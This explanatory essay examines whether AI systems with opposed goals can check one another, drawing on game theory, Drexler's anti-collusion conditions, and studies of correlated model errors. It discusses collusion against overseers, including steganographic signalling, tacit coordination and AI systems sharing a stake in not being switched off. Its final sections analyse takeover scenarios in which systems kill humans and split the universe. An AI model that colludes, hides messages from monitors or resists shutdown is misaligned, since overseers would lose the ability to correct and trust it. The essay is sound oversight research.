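# AI systems with opposed utility functions as checks on one another

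## What it means for two AI systems to have opposed goals

One proposal for overseeing an AI system that people cannot trust is to have a second AI system with opposed goals check its work. Suppose a company has an AI model write software faster than its engineers can read it, and has another model review the code. The engineers have no more reason to trust the reviewer than the author, and if both models would rather a flaw go unreported, the review is worthless. But if the reviewer would lose whatever the author would gain from a hidden flaw, it has a reason to report the flaw, whether or not it cares about the company.

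Much of the disagreement about this idea is about how opposed the goals would have to be. Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have both written about advanced AI for many years, disagreed about this in a 2022 exchange. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has exact terms for degrees of opposition.

### Utility functions and exact opposition

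A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes ordinal utilities, which record only the order of preference, from cardinal utilities, which also record how much the agent prefers one outcome to another. Cardinal utilities are necessary when outcomes depend on chance, because the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. An AI system faces such a gamble when it decides whether to hide something and might get caught.

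Even cardinal utilities have no natural zero or unit. If you multiply all of an agent's utilities by 3 and add 40, the agent will still make the same choice between any two gambles, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how warm it is. More generally, *u* and *a·u + b* represent the same preferences whenever *a* is positive, and replacing one with the other is called positive rescaling. Because utilities can be rescaled this way, we can't compare one agent's 7 with another agent's 5.

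Two agents are exactly opposed when, after rescaling, one utility function is the negative of the other over all outcomes. A game between them is zero-sum, meaning that their payoffs add up to zero however it ends. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs always add up to some other fixed number. For example, if two models divide ten hours of computing time and each values every hour at 1, their payoffs always total 10. Subtracting 5 from each model's payoff makes the game zero-sum, so game theorists treat the two kinds of game alike.

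Two agents can rank outcomes in reverse order and still be only partly opposed, meaning that they disagree about some outcomes but both prefer others. Suppose a data centre can go wholly to system A, wholly to system B, or half to each. A values these outcomes at 10, 0 and 6, and B values them at 0, 10 and 6, so their rankings are reversed. But a coin toss for the whole data centre is worth 5 to each system, and an even split is worth 6, so both would choose the split over the toss. A shared stake is anything that two otherwise opposed agents both want. For AI systems, the usual candidate is not being switched off.

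### A zero-sum game and a prisoner's dilemma

The earlier code review example can be simplified to a guessing game. The author hides a flaw in one of two files, and the reviewer has time to inspect only one. Each cell of the table lists the reviewer's payoff first and the author's second.

| | Author uses file 1 | Author uses file 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer inspects file 1** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
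| **Reviewer inspects file 2** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Game theorists call this game matching pennies. In every cell, one player would have done better by choosing differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies in which no player has an incentive to change its own strategy given what the others are doing. The only equilibrium here is for both players to choose between the files at random with equal probability. Each then has an expected payoff of 0 and can't raise it alone. For example, if the author picks each file half the time, the reviewer finds the flaw half the time whichever file it checks.

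Every cell sums to zero, so every gamble over the cells does too, and anything one player gains the other must lose. This means there is no Pareto improvement (a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off) on the equilibrium or on any other result of this game. Bacharach (2018) writes in *Zero-Sum Games* that there is "nothing for them to cooperate about". This holds even if the players can talk freely and sign binding contracts, because they would never both want to sign one.

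The prisoner's dilemma is different. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each know of a fault in the other and can either expose it to the overseers or keep silent. The payoffs, with A's listed first, are those the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses for the standard version of the game.

| | B keeps silent | B exposes A |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A exposes B** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

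If B keeps silent, A gets 3 by exposing B and 2 by keeping silent. If B exposes A, A gets 1 by exposing B in return and 0 by keeping silent. Exposing B is better for A either way, and the same is true for B with the roles reversed, so the equilibrium is mutual exposure, with 1 for each. Yet both systems would prefer mutual silence to that, since it gives each of them 2. Rescaling the utilities cannot turn this into a zero-sum game, because rescaling never changes which of two outcomes an agent prefers, and in a zero-sum game two agents never both prefer the same one.

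The overseers want the equilibrium, in which each system reports the other, because they then learn of both faults. The danger for them is that both systems stay silent, which is a Pareto improvement for the two systems. In a single round with no enforceable promises, the payoffs favor reporting. If the same systems play repeatedly, or can commit themselves in advance, they may be able to sustain silence.

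The overseers can also change the game by how they respond to reports. Suppose they react to any report by suspending both systems while they investigate, so that a system that exposes a silent partner gets 1 instead of 3. The game then becomes a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a deer only together. Exposure is no longer always the better choice, because a system that expects the other to stay silent does best by staying silent too. Mutual silence and mutual exposure are now both equilibria, and both systems prefer mutual silence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in a stag hunt, talking beforehand may make the jointly better equilibrium more likely because the players can reassure one another, even though nobody can enforce a promise. The overseers' precaution alone would put two AI systems with a message channel in that position.

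### The overseers are a third party

Neither table includes the people in charge, who have preferences of their own. A contest between two AI systems can leave both systems better off and those people worse off. For example, two petrol stations on the same road compete for every driver, but if both raise their prices, both earn more and the drivers pay more.

The same can happen in the guessing game. The author and the reviewer are exactly opposed over the four cells of the table, but the table leaves out much of what can happen to them. For example, the overseers might shut both systems down. If both would rather keep running, they share an interest in avoiding that outcome, so they are only partly opposed over this larger set of outcomes. Exact opposition would mean that the reviewer welcomes every outcome, including its own shutdown, to the same degree that the author dislikes it. So when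 somebody describes two systems as adversaries, it helps to ask which outcomes they are opposed over.

### Collusion, shared error and antagonism

Now suppose the author hands in flawed code and the reviewer approves it. Several quite different things may have happened.

Two AI systems may agree to collude. In the most open form of collusion, the models discuss how to do well together, and overseers can catch this by reading the messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this explicit collusion and warns that training agents against the monitor's alarms gives them an incentive to find other ways to collude. One way is steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. The signal might be in the choice of words or topic, or in the size and timing of a bid.

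Alternatively, the two models may have colluded without exchanging any messages. Over many rounds, each may have learned that the other responds to harsh reviews with harsh ones and to lenient reviews with lenient ones, until both approved everything. Economists call this tacit collusion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of German petrol stations. After stations adopted pricing software, margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three competitors, although the programs had no explicit channel for communicating.

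Competition law generally allows firms to follow one another's prices unless somebody can prove an agreement or an intent, as *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) acknowledges. The paper argues that this tolerance assumes independent firms find tacit collusion difficult and unstable, and that the assumption fails for AI agents. Intent is hard to prove in any case. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) observes that nobody can verify whether human executives coordinate by strategic reasoning or by rules of thumb learned from experience, and that enforcement against tacit collusion therefore targets conduct.

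AI researchers also differ on what counts as collusion. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, are chiefly worried about secret collusion, in which agents covertly coordinate to steer outcomes, suppress information or undermine oversight. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies the term to any undesired cooperation between autonomous AI agents. The broader definition is better for someone who relies on one model to check another. A reviewer that passes bad code out of habit fails as a check just as completely as one that agreed to pass it, so collusion should cover any cooperation between AI systems that defeats the check, intended or not. Whether the systems made an agreement still matters for detection, because reading their messages will reveal an agreement but may miss a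 habit.

The reviewer may also have made the same honest mistake as the author. Developers train many models on similar text with similar methods, and build some from the same earlier model. If that training left both unable to recognise a certain kind of flaw, the author will write it and the reviewer will pass it. This shared error involves no cooperation and benefits neither model. One way to tell it from collusion is to show the reviewer the same flaw in code from a different author. If the reviewer still misses the flaw, it probably cannot recognise it. If it catches the flaw only when the code is not its partner's, collusion is a serious possibility, though the partner's style may simply make the flaw easier to overlook.

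Giving two AI systems opposed goals does not correct the errors they share. A reviewer may try hard to find the author's mistakes and still be unable to detect the ones it would also make. A reviewer with different training might help, but having different goals does not mean it was trained differently.

The proposal is meant to produce antagonism, where one AI system acts against another's interests even though both could gain by cooperating against their overseers. In the prisoner's dilemma above, exposing the other system is antagonism. Antagonism is easily mistaken for honesty, because a reviewer whose only aim is to harm the system whose work it reviews will report real flaws. It will also invent flaws if the overseers are likely to believe them, so the overseers still need a way to test accusations. A reviewer may instead report a flaw because its instructions require it to, and such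 a report is poor evidence that the two systems have opposed interests.

### Reward is not utility

All of this treats AI systems as agents with utility functions. Developers do not write a utility function into a language model, and the way they build the model makes it hard to know whether it has one. A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers have the network predict each next word fragment in an enormous body of text, and they adjust the weights to make the correct fragment more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers then tune it further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward. The rewards may come from human raters, a second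 model that imitates such raters, or a program that tests code the model has written. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The reward is an input to the algorithm that adjusts the model, and it covers only what the model did in training. A utility function describes what an agent prefers among all outcomes, including many that never occurred in training. The same reward can therefore fit several utility functions. Suppose a reviewer model earns a point for every flaw that a test confirms. It might come to prefer that code be free of flaws, or it might look for flaws only as a means of pleasing its raters or staying in use. In training, these preferences could all produce the same reviews and earn the same points. The difference would show only in a new situation, such as when reporting a flaw would lead the company to retire both the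 reviewer and the model that wrote the code.

The model may also have no utility function in the strict sense. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent whose preferences meet four consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning guarantees that a model's choices meet those conditions. One can still use "interests" loosely to mean whatever a model's behaviour tends to bring about across many situations, but then "exactly opposed" is a loose description too.

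Developers can easily make two models' rewards zero-sum by taking a point from the author whenever they give one to the reviewer, but the proposal needs the models' goals to be opposed too. Both models may also have come to favour something that the scoring never touched, such as their own continued operation, and only experiments can show what models learn from a reward. Anyone with access to the training program can confirm that the rewards sum to zero, but nobody can yet read a model's utility function from its weights.

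## Drexler's proposal: many different AI systems that criticise one another

In a short section of *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that overseers could get trustworthy answers from a group of AI systems without trusting any one of them. Some researchers believe that sufficiently capable AI systems would always collude against the people in charge, which would make it useless to have one system check another. Drexler argued that collusion is fragile and that developers can easily create the conditions that disrupt it.

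Drexler had the idea long before he wrote the report. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish it around 1990, and he regrets any confusion the delay may have caused. By 2019 he could also cite Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who had written in 2015 that the case for inevitable collusion rested on assumptions nobody had made explicit. When Drexler republished the section online in 2022, he complained that he still had not seen an explicit argument, seven years after Christiano's remark.

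The original section is about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. The 2025 version places them in a larger arrangement that Drexler calls an agency architecture. Several models compete to propose plans and to criticise the proposals. People choose a plan, advised by other models that compete to point out problems. Specialised AI agents then carry out the plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while other systems monitor the work and report to people. Drexler compares this to how human organisations already divide large tasks.

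### Six conditions that help collusion and six that disrupt it

Drexler listed five conditions that make collusion easier and five contrasting ones that make it harder. The 2022 post added a sixth pair, about communication, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* keeps all twelve.

| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of systems** | Few | Many |
| **Effect of a defector** | Collusion works even if some refuse | Collusion fails unless everyone takes part |
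| **Likeness** | Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, adversarial objectives |
| **Communication** | Any two systems can exchange information | Information flows only through limited channels |
| **Repetition** | Repeated decisions, visible to the others | Single decisions, mostly hidden from the others |
| **Knowledge** | All the systems know these circumstances, and know that the others do | The systems lack shared knowledge of their strategic situation |

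The number of systems matters mainly in combination with the second condition. If a plan passes once six of ten models approve it, a conspiracy needs only six members, and a larger pool of reviewers may make them easier to find. One reader of the 2022 post made a similar point about dictators, who purge their inner circles because a large circle gives a plotter more people to recruit. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder. The two claims are compatible, because a coup needs only enough people to carry it out, while a secret that any member can reveal is safe only if every member stays silent. Adding reviewers therefore helps if a single credible objection can stop the plan.

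Overseers can also reward systems that defect. Competition authorities do this with leniency programmes, which offer immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* gives the example of the European truck makers' cartel, which MAN revealed, escaping a fine of about 1.2 billion euros.

The third condition covers differences in both history (training data and methods) and objectives. Systems with different histories are less likely to share blind spots and less able to predict one another's choices. Systems with adversarial objectives have a reason to expose one another. Opposed goals are only one part of one of the six conditions, and none of the conditions requires them to be exactly opposed. If the other conditions hold, partly opposed systems may fail to collude because they can't organise it.

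Limiting communication between AI systems makes it harder for them to collude. For example, overseers might send a proposer's plan to a critic and read the critic's report themselves, without letting the critic reply to the proposer. The two models then can't negotiate, although the proposer could still try to hide a message in the plan.

Systems that interact repeatedly can sustain silence by rewarding and punishing one another, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Drexler suggests using fixed models that keep no memory of earlier questions, so that each decision is a one-off. Hiding the decisions also helps, because conspirators can't punish a defector they can't identify. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* describes the same effect in auctions. In an open auction, cartel members can see one another's bids and retaliate at once, while a sealed bid lets a member undercut the cartel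 before the others find out.

The last condition is that the systems have limited knowledge of their situation. A critic can't work out whether it is safe to stay silent about a flaw in a plan if it doesn't know how many other critics will see the plan, whether they are copies of itself, or whether the overseers planted the flaw as a test. Drexler proposes giving each system the information its task requires and often leaving out its general circumstances.

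Drexler also argues that developers would adopt most of these measures anyway, because competing proposals produce better answers, varied critics catch more mistakes, and fixed models give stable results. This argument is most convincing for systems that answer single questions. An agent that works on a project for weeks needs to remember what it has done, and agents that share a project need to communicate. The agents that carry out plans in his 2025 architecture would therefore probably bring back memory and communication, two of the conditions that help collusion.

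In a footnote, Drexler considers a worst case in which each system infers from very little evidence that others like it exist, and each decides to cooperate with them without communicating. He replies that systems this clever would also infer that critics unlike themselves exist, and would see that deception was too risky. His reply depends on the systems actually being different, since systems this clever would also infer it if their critics were much like them.

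### What independent critics are worth

Suppose *n* critics examine a deceptive plan, and any one of them can expose the deception. Each critic stays silent with probability *q*, either because it misses the deception or because it prefers not to report it. If the critics' silences are independent, the plan survives with probability *qⁿ*. Many poor critics can then provide a strong check. If each stays silent 80 per cent of the time, a single critic lets through 80 per cent of deceptive plans, but twenty let through only about 1 per cent.

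Now suppose the critics have something in common. On a fraction *c* of deceptive plans they all do the same thing, so that either all are silent (with probability *q*) or all object. On the remaining plans they act independently. Each critic is exactly as reliable as before, but the chance that a deceptive plan survives is now

*cq + (1 − c)qⁿ*.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the overseers add critics, while the first stays the same. In this model, *c* is also the correlation between any two critics' silences, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. The table shows how often a deceptive plan survives when *q* is 0.8.

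| Critics | Independent (*c* = 0) | Partly correlated (*c* = 0.25) | Identical (*c* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 45% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 28% | 80% |
| 20 | 1% | 21% | 80% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 20% | 80% |

Adding more critics cannot bring the survival rate below 20 per cent when the correlation is 0.25, and does not lower it at all when the critics are identical.

The rule that one objection is enough would also lead the overseers to reject many honest plans. If twenty critics each wrongly accuse 5 per cent of honest plans, independently of one another, 64 per cent of honest plans will draw at least one accusation. The overseers can't reject every plan that draws an objection, so here too they need a way to test accusations.

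### How far different language models share errors

Several groups have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Most studied panels of model judges, which grade answers or label text, often by majority vote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with their most common label. The models' error rates ranged from 28 to 36 per cent. If their errors were independent, the expected number of pairs on which all nine were wrong would be 0.04. The actual number was 51.

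Some of this overlap could be due to items that are hard or ambiguous for anyone. To test this, Kohli grouped the items by how much the human labellers disagreed and recalculated how accurate an independent panel would be. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent accuracy by majority vote, while the real panel reached 72 per cent. Differences in difficulty explained only 7 to 14 per cent of that gap, depending on how finely Kohli divided the items.

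A standard formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into a number of effective votes. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are equivalent to *k / (1 + (k − 1)r)* independent judges. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, so even unlimited similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports between 2.0 and 2.2 effective votes on three datasets for a panel of 32 models doing the same kind of task.

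The number of effective votes is a better guide to majority voting than to Drexler's scheme, which needs only one critic to object. Judged by how often at least one model was right, Kohli's panel did better than its two effective votes suggest. A single model was wrong on 32 per cent of items on average, but all nine were wrong together on only 5 per cent. Adding critics like these would help, though they would provide far less protection than independent ones. But on some items the overseers would have to recognise that one model was right and the other eight were wrong.

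Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

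Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market that closely resembles the calculation about critics. Each of twenty firms picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, all twenty firms would reject a given applicant with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. In the simulation, around 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job, so the figure includes shared correct judgements as well as shared errors.

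The overlap appears to grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity that adjusts for the models' accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions, so agreement alone is weak evidence that they think alike. The measure takes the agreement between two models' answers, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest excess possible. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model was.

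Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy, which suggests that a critic may be worst at judging a proposer whose errors are like its own. The similarity scores came from multiple-choice questions, and the researchers note that their correlations don't establish causation.

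Newer models show the same pattern as the older ones in that study. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, made by three rival companies, choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) were right only 66 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

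It is unclear why different models make similar errors. Hossain and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning by reinforcement learning was a cause, and found that it slightly reduced the correlation between the errors of three small models. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed adds little variety. Two judges that differed only in this seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average between different models in the same comparison.

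The most promising remedy is to mix strong and weak models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of a frontier model and those of a small open-weight one. Adding the five small models to six frontier models raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. Li and colleagues took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with models ranked between 15th and 32nd, which made the panels more diverse and slightly more accurate. But more independence did not always improve decisions. In the 400 cases, the three leading models scored 93.3 per cent by majority vote, against 91.5 per cent for the mixed panel of eleven.

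None of these experiments gave a model any reason not to report a fault it had found, so they measure only shared error. If the critics also had a common motive for not reporting faults, their failures to report them would be even more closely correlated.

### Readers' objections and the "there exists" standard

One reader of Drexler's 2022 post questioned several of the conditions meant to disrupt collusion. The reader argued that copies of the same model have no reason to expose one another if each reasons that the others will make the same choice it does. Drexler accepted that copies would "collude" in the trivial sense of giving the same deceptive answer to the same question, and said that for some purposes overseers should count them as a single source. The column for identical critics in the critics calculation covers this case.

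Drexler thought some restrictions would still work on copies. Without a channel between them, copies can't coordinate on anything that requires new shared information, and without a common clock they can't synchronise their actions. Overseers can also save a copy of a system and run it repeatedly under different conditions, which gives them many chances to catch a lie. A proposer and its critic also need not be copies of each other. But the measurements of shared error weaken this last point, since models from different makers can still behave partly like copies.

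The same reader doubted that anyone could limit communication, because companies would deploy many models over the internet, where most of the economic value is. The reader also expected leading models to share much of their knowledge, because they had learned from a large part of everything ever written. Drexler replied that each point shows that one of the six mechanisms might fail for some systems or channels, but the other five remain.

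The six mechanisms are less separate than that reply implies. Training models on the same text gives them shared knowledge but also makes them more similar, which weakens the third condition. Models with a free channel can use it to tell one another how many critics there are and who is watching. A single failure can therefore remove several protections at once.

A disagreement about the standard of proof underlay these exchanges. Drexler described his case as a "there exists" argument against a "for all" claim. His opponents claim that all groups of superintelligent systems will collude, so he needs only one possible group that would not. Describing a different arrangement that fails doesn't refute him.

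The logic is sound, but the reader thought the standard unhelpful, because people with limited time and money need to know how likely each approach is to succeed when deciding which to pursue. The reader had claimed only that copies were reasonably likely to collude and that nobody knew how to prevent it. Drexler agreed that such considerations need weighing. He added that using several systems as checks would complement efforts to make each system more trustworthy.

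Yudkowsky granted that some possible set of superintelligences would betray one another, and gave two systems with exactly opposite utility functions as a possible candidate. He doubted that present training methods could produce such a set. Drexler's standard does not settle whether they could, because an arrangement may be possible even if nobody is able to build or recognise it.

### Karnofsky's checks and balances

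Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, makes a more cautious case in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. He lists "AI checks and balances" as one of three hopes, alongside learning to read what goes on inside AI systems and building systems with deliberately limited abilities. He borrows the researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't judge the candidates directly, but may be able to have them criticise one another and then check a few basic facts.

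The critics in this version have different incentives from the systems they check. One model might earn reward for any answer that people rate highly, while an auditor earns reward for convincing arguments that a highly rated answer is misleading. Karnofsky gives the example of security flaws in software. An AI system with hidden aims might notice a flaw and keep it secret until it can combine it with others. A system trained only to find and repair flaws has much less reason to wait. It has even less reason if it competes with several similar systems and must find flaws they missed to score even moderately well, particularly when no system can predict what the others will report.

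This builds the prisoner's dilemma's incentive to defect into training. Its weak point is that the reward an AI is trained on can differ from its utility function. Karnofsky acknowledges this, warning that even auditors might best serve their own unintended aims by keeping silent about the most important problems they find.

To make coordination harder, Drexler suggests using groups of varied systems, some of them weaker and therefore less dangerous. A powerful system would then have to deceive many different checkers as well as the people. He also says oversight could fail without collusion if two AI systems argue about whether one of them is deceiving its overseers and the argument becomes too difficult for any person to judge.

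Karnofsky does not claim that the hopes outweigh the difficulties. He has little sympathy for anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent. He writes that checks that work on AI systems of roughly human ability might later fail, possibly without any outward sign, if the systems learned to coordinate so well that using one to supervise another became hopeless.

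### The answer from Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the whole approach in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI systems smart enough to matter will probably collude. They imagine a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The sociopaths begin in warring factions, and the children keep a chest of treasure from which they reward anyone who informs on a plot. This can work only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

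The comparison rightly suggests that rewards for defection can stop AI systems from colluding only while the overseers control those rewards. A group that could seize everything by cooperating would have little interest in a reward for informing on the others. But the sociopaths in the comparison live together, talk freely, remember one another and know who rules the city, which are conditions Drexler wants to prevent. His oracles would be isolated, and each would answer a single question without knowing which other systems had received it.

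Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence against that separation. They note that current models can send one another secret messages, even when developers trained them separately. A restricted channel may therefore carry more than its designers intend.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that every additional system brings new ways to fail. A monitor must be smart enough to understand the tricks of the system it watches, but not so smart that people need to worry about the monitor itself. The tests of judges show part of this difficulty, since the small models with the most independent errors were also wrong about a third of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if people can't get good work from one AI system, adding more is unlikely to help. Drexler, however, had claimed that adding untrustworthy components can make the whole safer if they are suitably arranged. The critics calculation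 supports his claim to the extent that the components fail independently.

Their last argument concerns the tasks people would give the systems, such as working out how to build a superintelligence that reliably serves human interests. If AI systems with other goals succeeded at this task, they would lose any chance of controlling the future, so their motive to cooperate with one another would be strongest just as the work neared completion. Drexler could answer that a system with no memory, working on one narrow question, would not know how close the work was to completion. But he too wants to apply these systems to AI safety, and a critic that is good at spotting deception by other AI systems has to know a great deal about such systems and how people oversee them. That makes his sixth condition, ignorance of the strategic situation, especially hard to maintain.

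## Two AIs with exactly opposite utility functions

Arguing in the comments under Drexler's 2022 post, Yudkowsky repeated the usual prediction that very capable AI systems would collude, but made an exception for systems with exactly opposite utility functions. He also predicts collusion in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. In a world with twenty superintelligences and humanity, he writes, the natural equilibrium is for the twenty to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

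Yudkowsky said that AI systems with different goals could still gain from cooperating unless their utility functions were negatives of each other, or something equally exotic. A commenter asked why developers couldn't give some systems utility functions that made them want to red-team the others, attacking them to find their faults. Yudkowsky replied that if somebody could make exactly two AIs whose utility functions were exact opposites, at least one might have an incentive to defect against the other. He called this "rather dangerous ground" but thought it hardly mattered, because building such a pair would take far more mastery of utility functions than anyone could get from "giant inscrutable matrices", his phrase for neural networks whose weights nobody can interpret.

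Jacob Cannell, who has argued for years that advanced AI will resemble the brain, thought two AIs could be opposed without having exactly opposite utility functions. Almost any ambitious long-term goal gives an agent a reason to gain power, so two agents with different plans for the galaxy will want the same resources. Cannell concluded that reality is a strictly zero-sum game for such agents, and that any coalition between them would last only until one was strong enough to overpower the other. He added that inverting a utility function is mathematically easy, for example by changing a goal of making paperclips into one of preventing them. Developers would need experiments to find out whether they can do this to a trained model, but we can work out what exact opposition would achieve without knowing the answer.

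### A coin flip for the universe

A pseudonymous commenter, TekhneMakre, replied to Cannell that two AI systems might both prefer to kill all humans and then flip a coin for the universe, rather than give people more time to decide to switch both systems off. The table gives the payoffs for two such systems, with A's first. The last column adds a shared stake, *c*, which each system receives if it is still running at the end.

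| | Selfish | Exactly opposed | Opposed, with a shared stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A gets the universe** | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 1 + *c*, −1 + *c* |
| **B gets the universe** | 0, 1 | −1, 1 | −1 + *c*, 1 + *c* |
| **People switch both off** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Takeover, then a fair coin flip** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | *c*, *c* |

The selfish systems care only about owning the universe themselves. If people switch both off, each gets 0, while the coin flip gives each an even chance of getting 1. Both therefore gain from a takeover, even if the coin is biased. A selfish system would prefer a 1 per cent chance of winning to certain shutdown, because losing to the other system is no worse for it than being shut down.

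For two AIs with exactly opposite utility functions, losing to the other is as much worse than shutdown as winning is better. If shutdown is worth 0 and winning is worth 1, a coin flip to decide the winner is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 to each, the same as shutdown, so neither has any reason to take part.

Cannell objected that an agent that cares only about owning the universe should be just as unhappy when nobody owns it as when its rival does. That is true of the selfish systems, but it means their game is not constant-sum. Their payoffs total 1 if either wins and 0 if neither does, and no rescaling makes the totals equal. Cannell then said that in the long run there is almost no chance that neither wins, since every conflict eventually has a winner. With only the other two outcomes possible, the game is constant-sum. But he also explained that he had not been imagining people who could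 switch the systems off, so his scenario has no human oversight. Anyone who proposes to have AI systems report one another to human overseers has to include the outcome in which the overseers shut both down.

TekhneMakre pointed out other common interests. A war between the systems would use up resources that both want, and a system might value half the universe more than half as much as the whole, as in the earlier example of the data centre. Cannell thought the resources lost in a fight over Earth would be tiny compared with a galaxy. He may be right, but his main prediction offers people little comfort even if it is correct, because the coalition would only need to last until the AI systems had taken over.

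### How much a small shared stake matters

The last column of the table shows what happens if the two systems are opposed about who gets the universe but would both rather keep running. The coin flip is now worth *c* to each and shutdown is worth 0, so both prefer the takeover for any *c* above zero. If the winner would switch off the loser, each gets *c* only half the time, so the coin flip is worth *c*/2, which is still more than shutdown.

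Any departure from exact opposition therefore weakens the protection, but a small departure makes takeover attractive to both systems only when their odds are nearly even. Suppose A wins with probability *p* instead of one half. The takeover is then worth 2*p* − 1 + *c* to A and 1 − 2*p* + *c* to B, and both are above zero only when *p* lies between (1 − *c*)/2 and (1 + *c*)/2. With a stake of 0.1, A's chance of winning must be between 45 and 55 per cent. Outside that range, the system with the worse odds prefers shutdown and has a reason to expose the plot. When *c* reaches 1, the payoffs are twice those of the selfish systems, and both prefer takeover as long as each has some chance of winning. Nearly opposed systems can therefore agree to a takeover only if they are about evenly matched or can bind themselves to something like a fair coin flip.

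The overseers could also remove nearly opposed systems' joint incentive to take over by credibly promising to keep both running. Suppose the overseers will leave both systems running with probability *s*, while a takeover followed by a fair coin flip would succeed with probability *q* and otherwise get both systems switched off. Human control is then worth *s·c* to each system, and the takeover is worth *q·c*. Whatever the size of the stake, both systems prefer the takeover only if *q* is greater than *s*. The promise would not deter selfish systems, because they gain nothing from running under human control and would take any chance at the universe.

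### Why exact opposites cannot both gain

The result for the coin flip holds for every plan. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the two utility functions, with *u*₂ = −*u*₁. Let *h* be continued human control and *x* be any alternative the two systems might arrange. If either involves chance, its utility is its expected utility. Suppose both systems strictly prefer *x* to *h*.

1. Since the first system prefers *x*, *u*₁(*x*) > *u*₁(*h*).
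2. Since the second prefers *x*, *u*₂(*x*) > *u*₂(*h*), which is the same as −*u*₁(*x*) > −*u*₁(*h*).
3. Multiplying by −1 reverses the inequality, so *u*₁(*x*) < *u*₁(*h*), which contradicts the first line.

Therefore, no plan is strictly better for both systems than continued human control. The same holds if *u*₂ = *b* − *a·u*₁ for some positive *a*, because the *b* cancels in the second line and dividing by *a* leads to the same contradiction.

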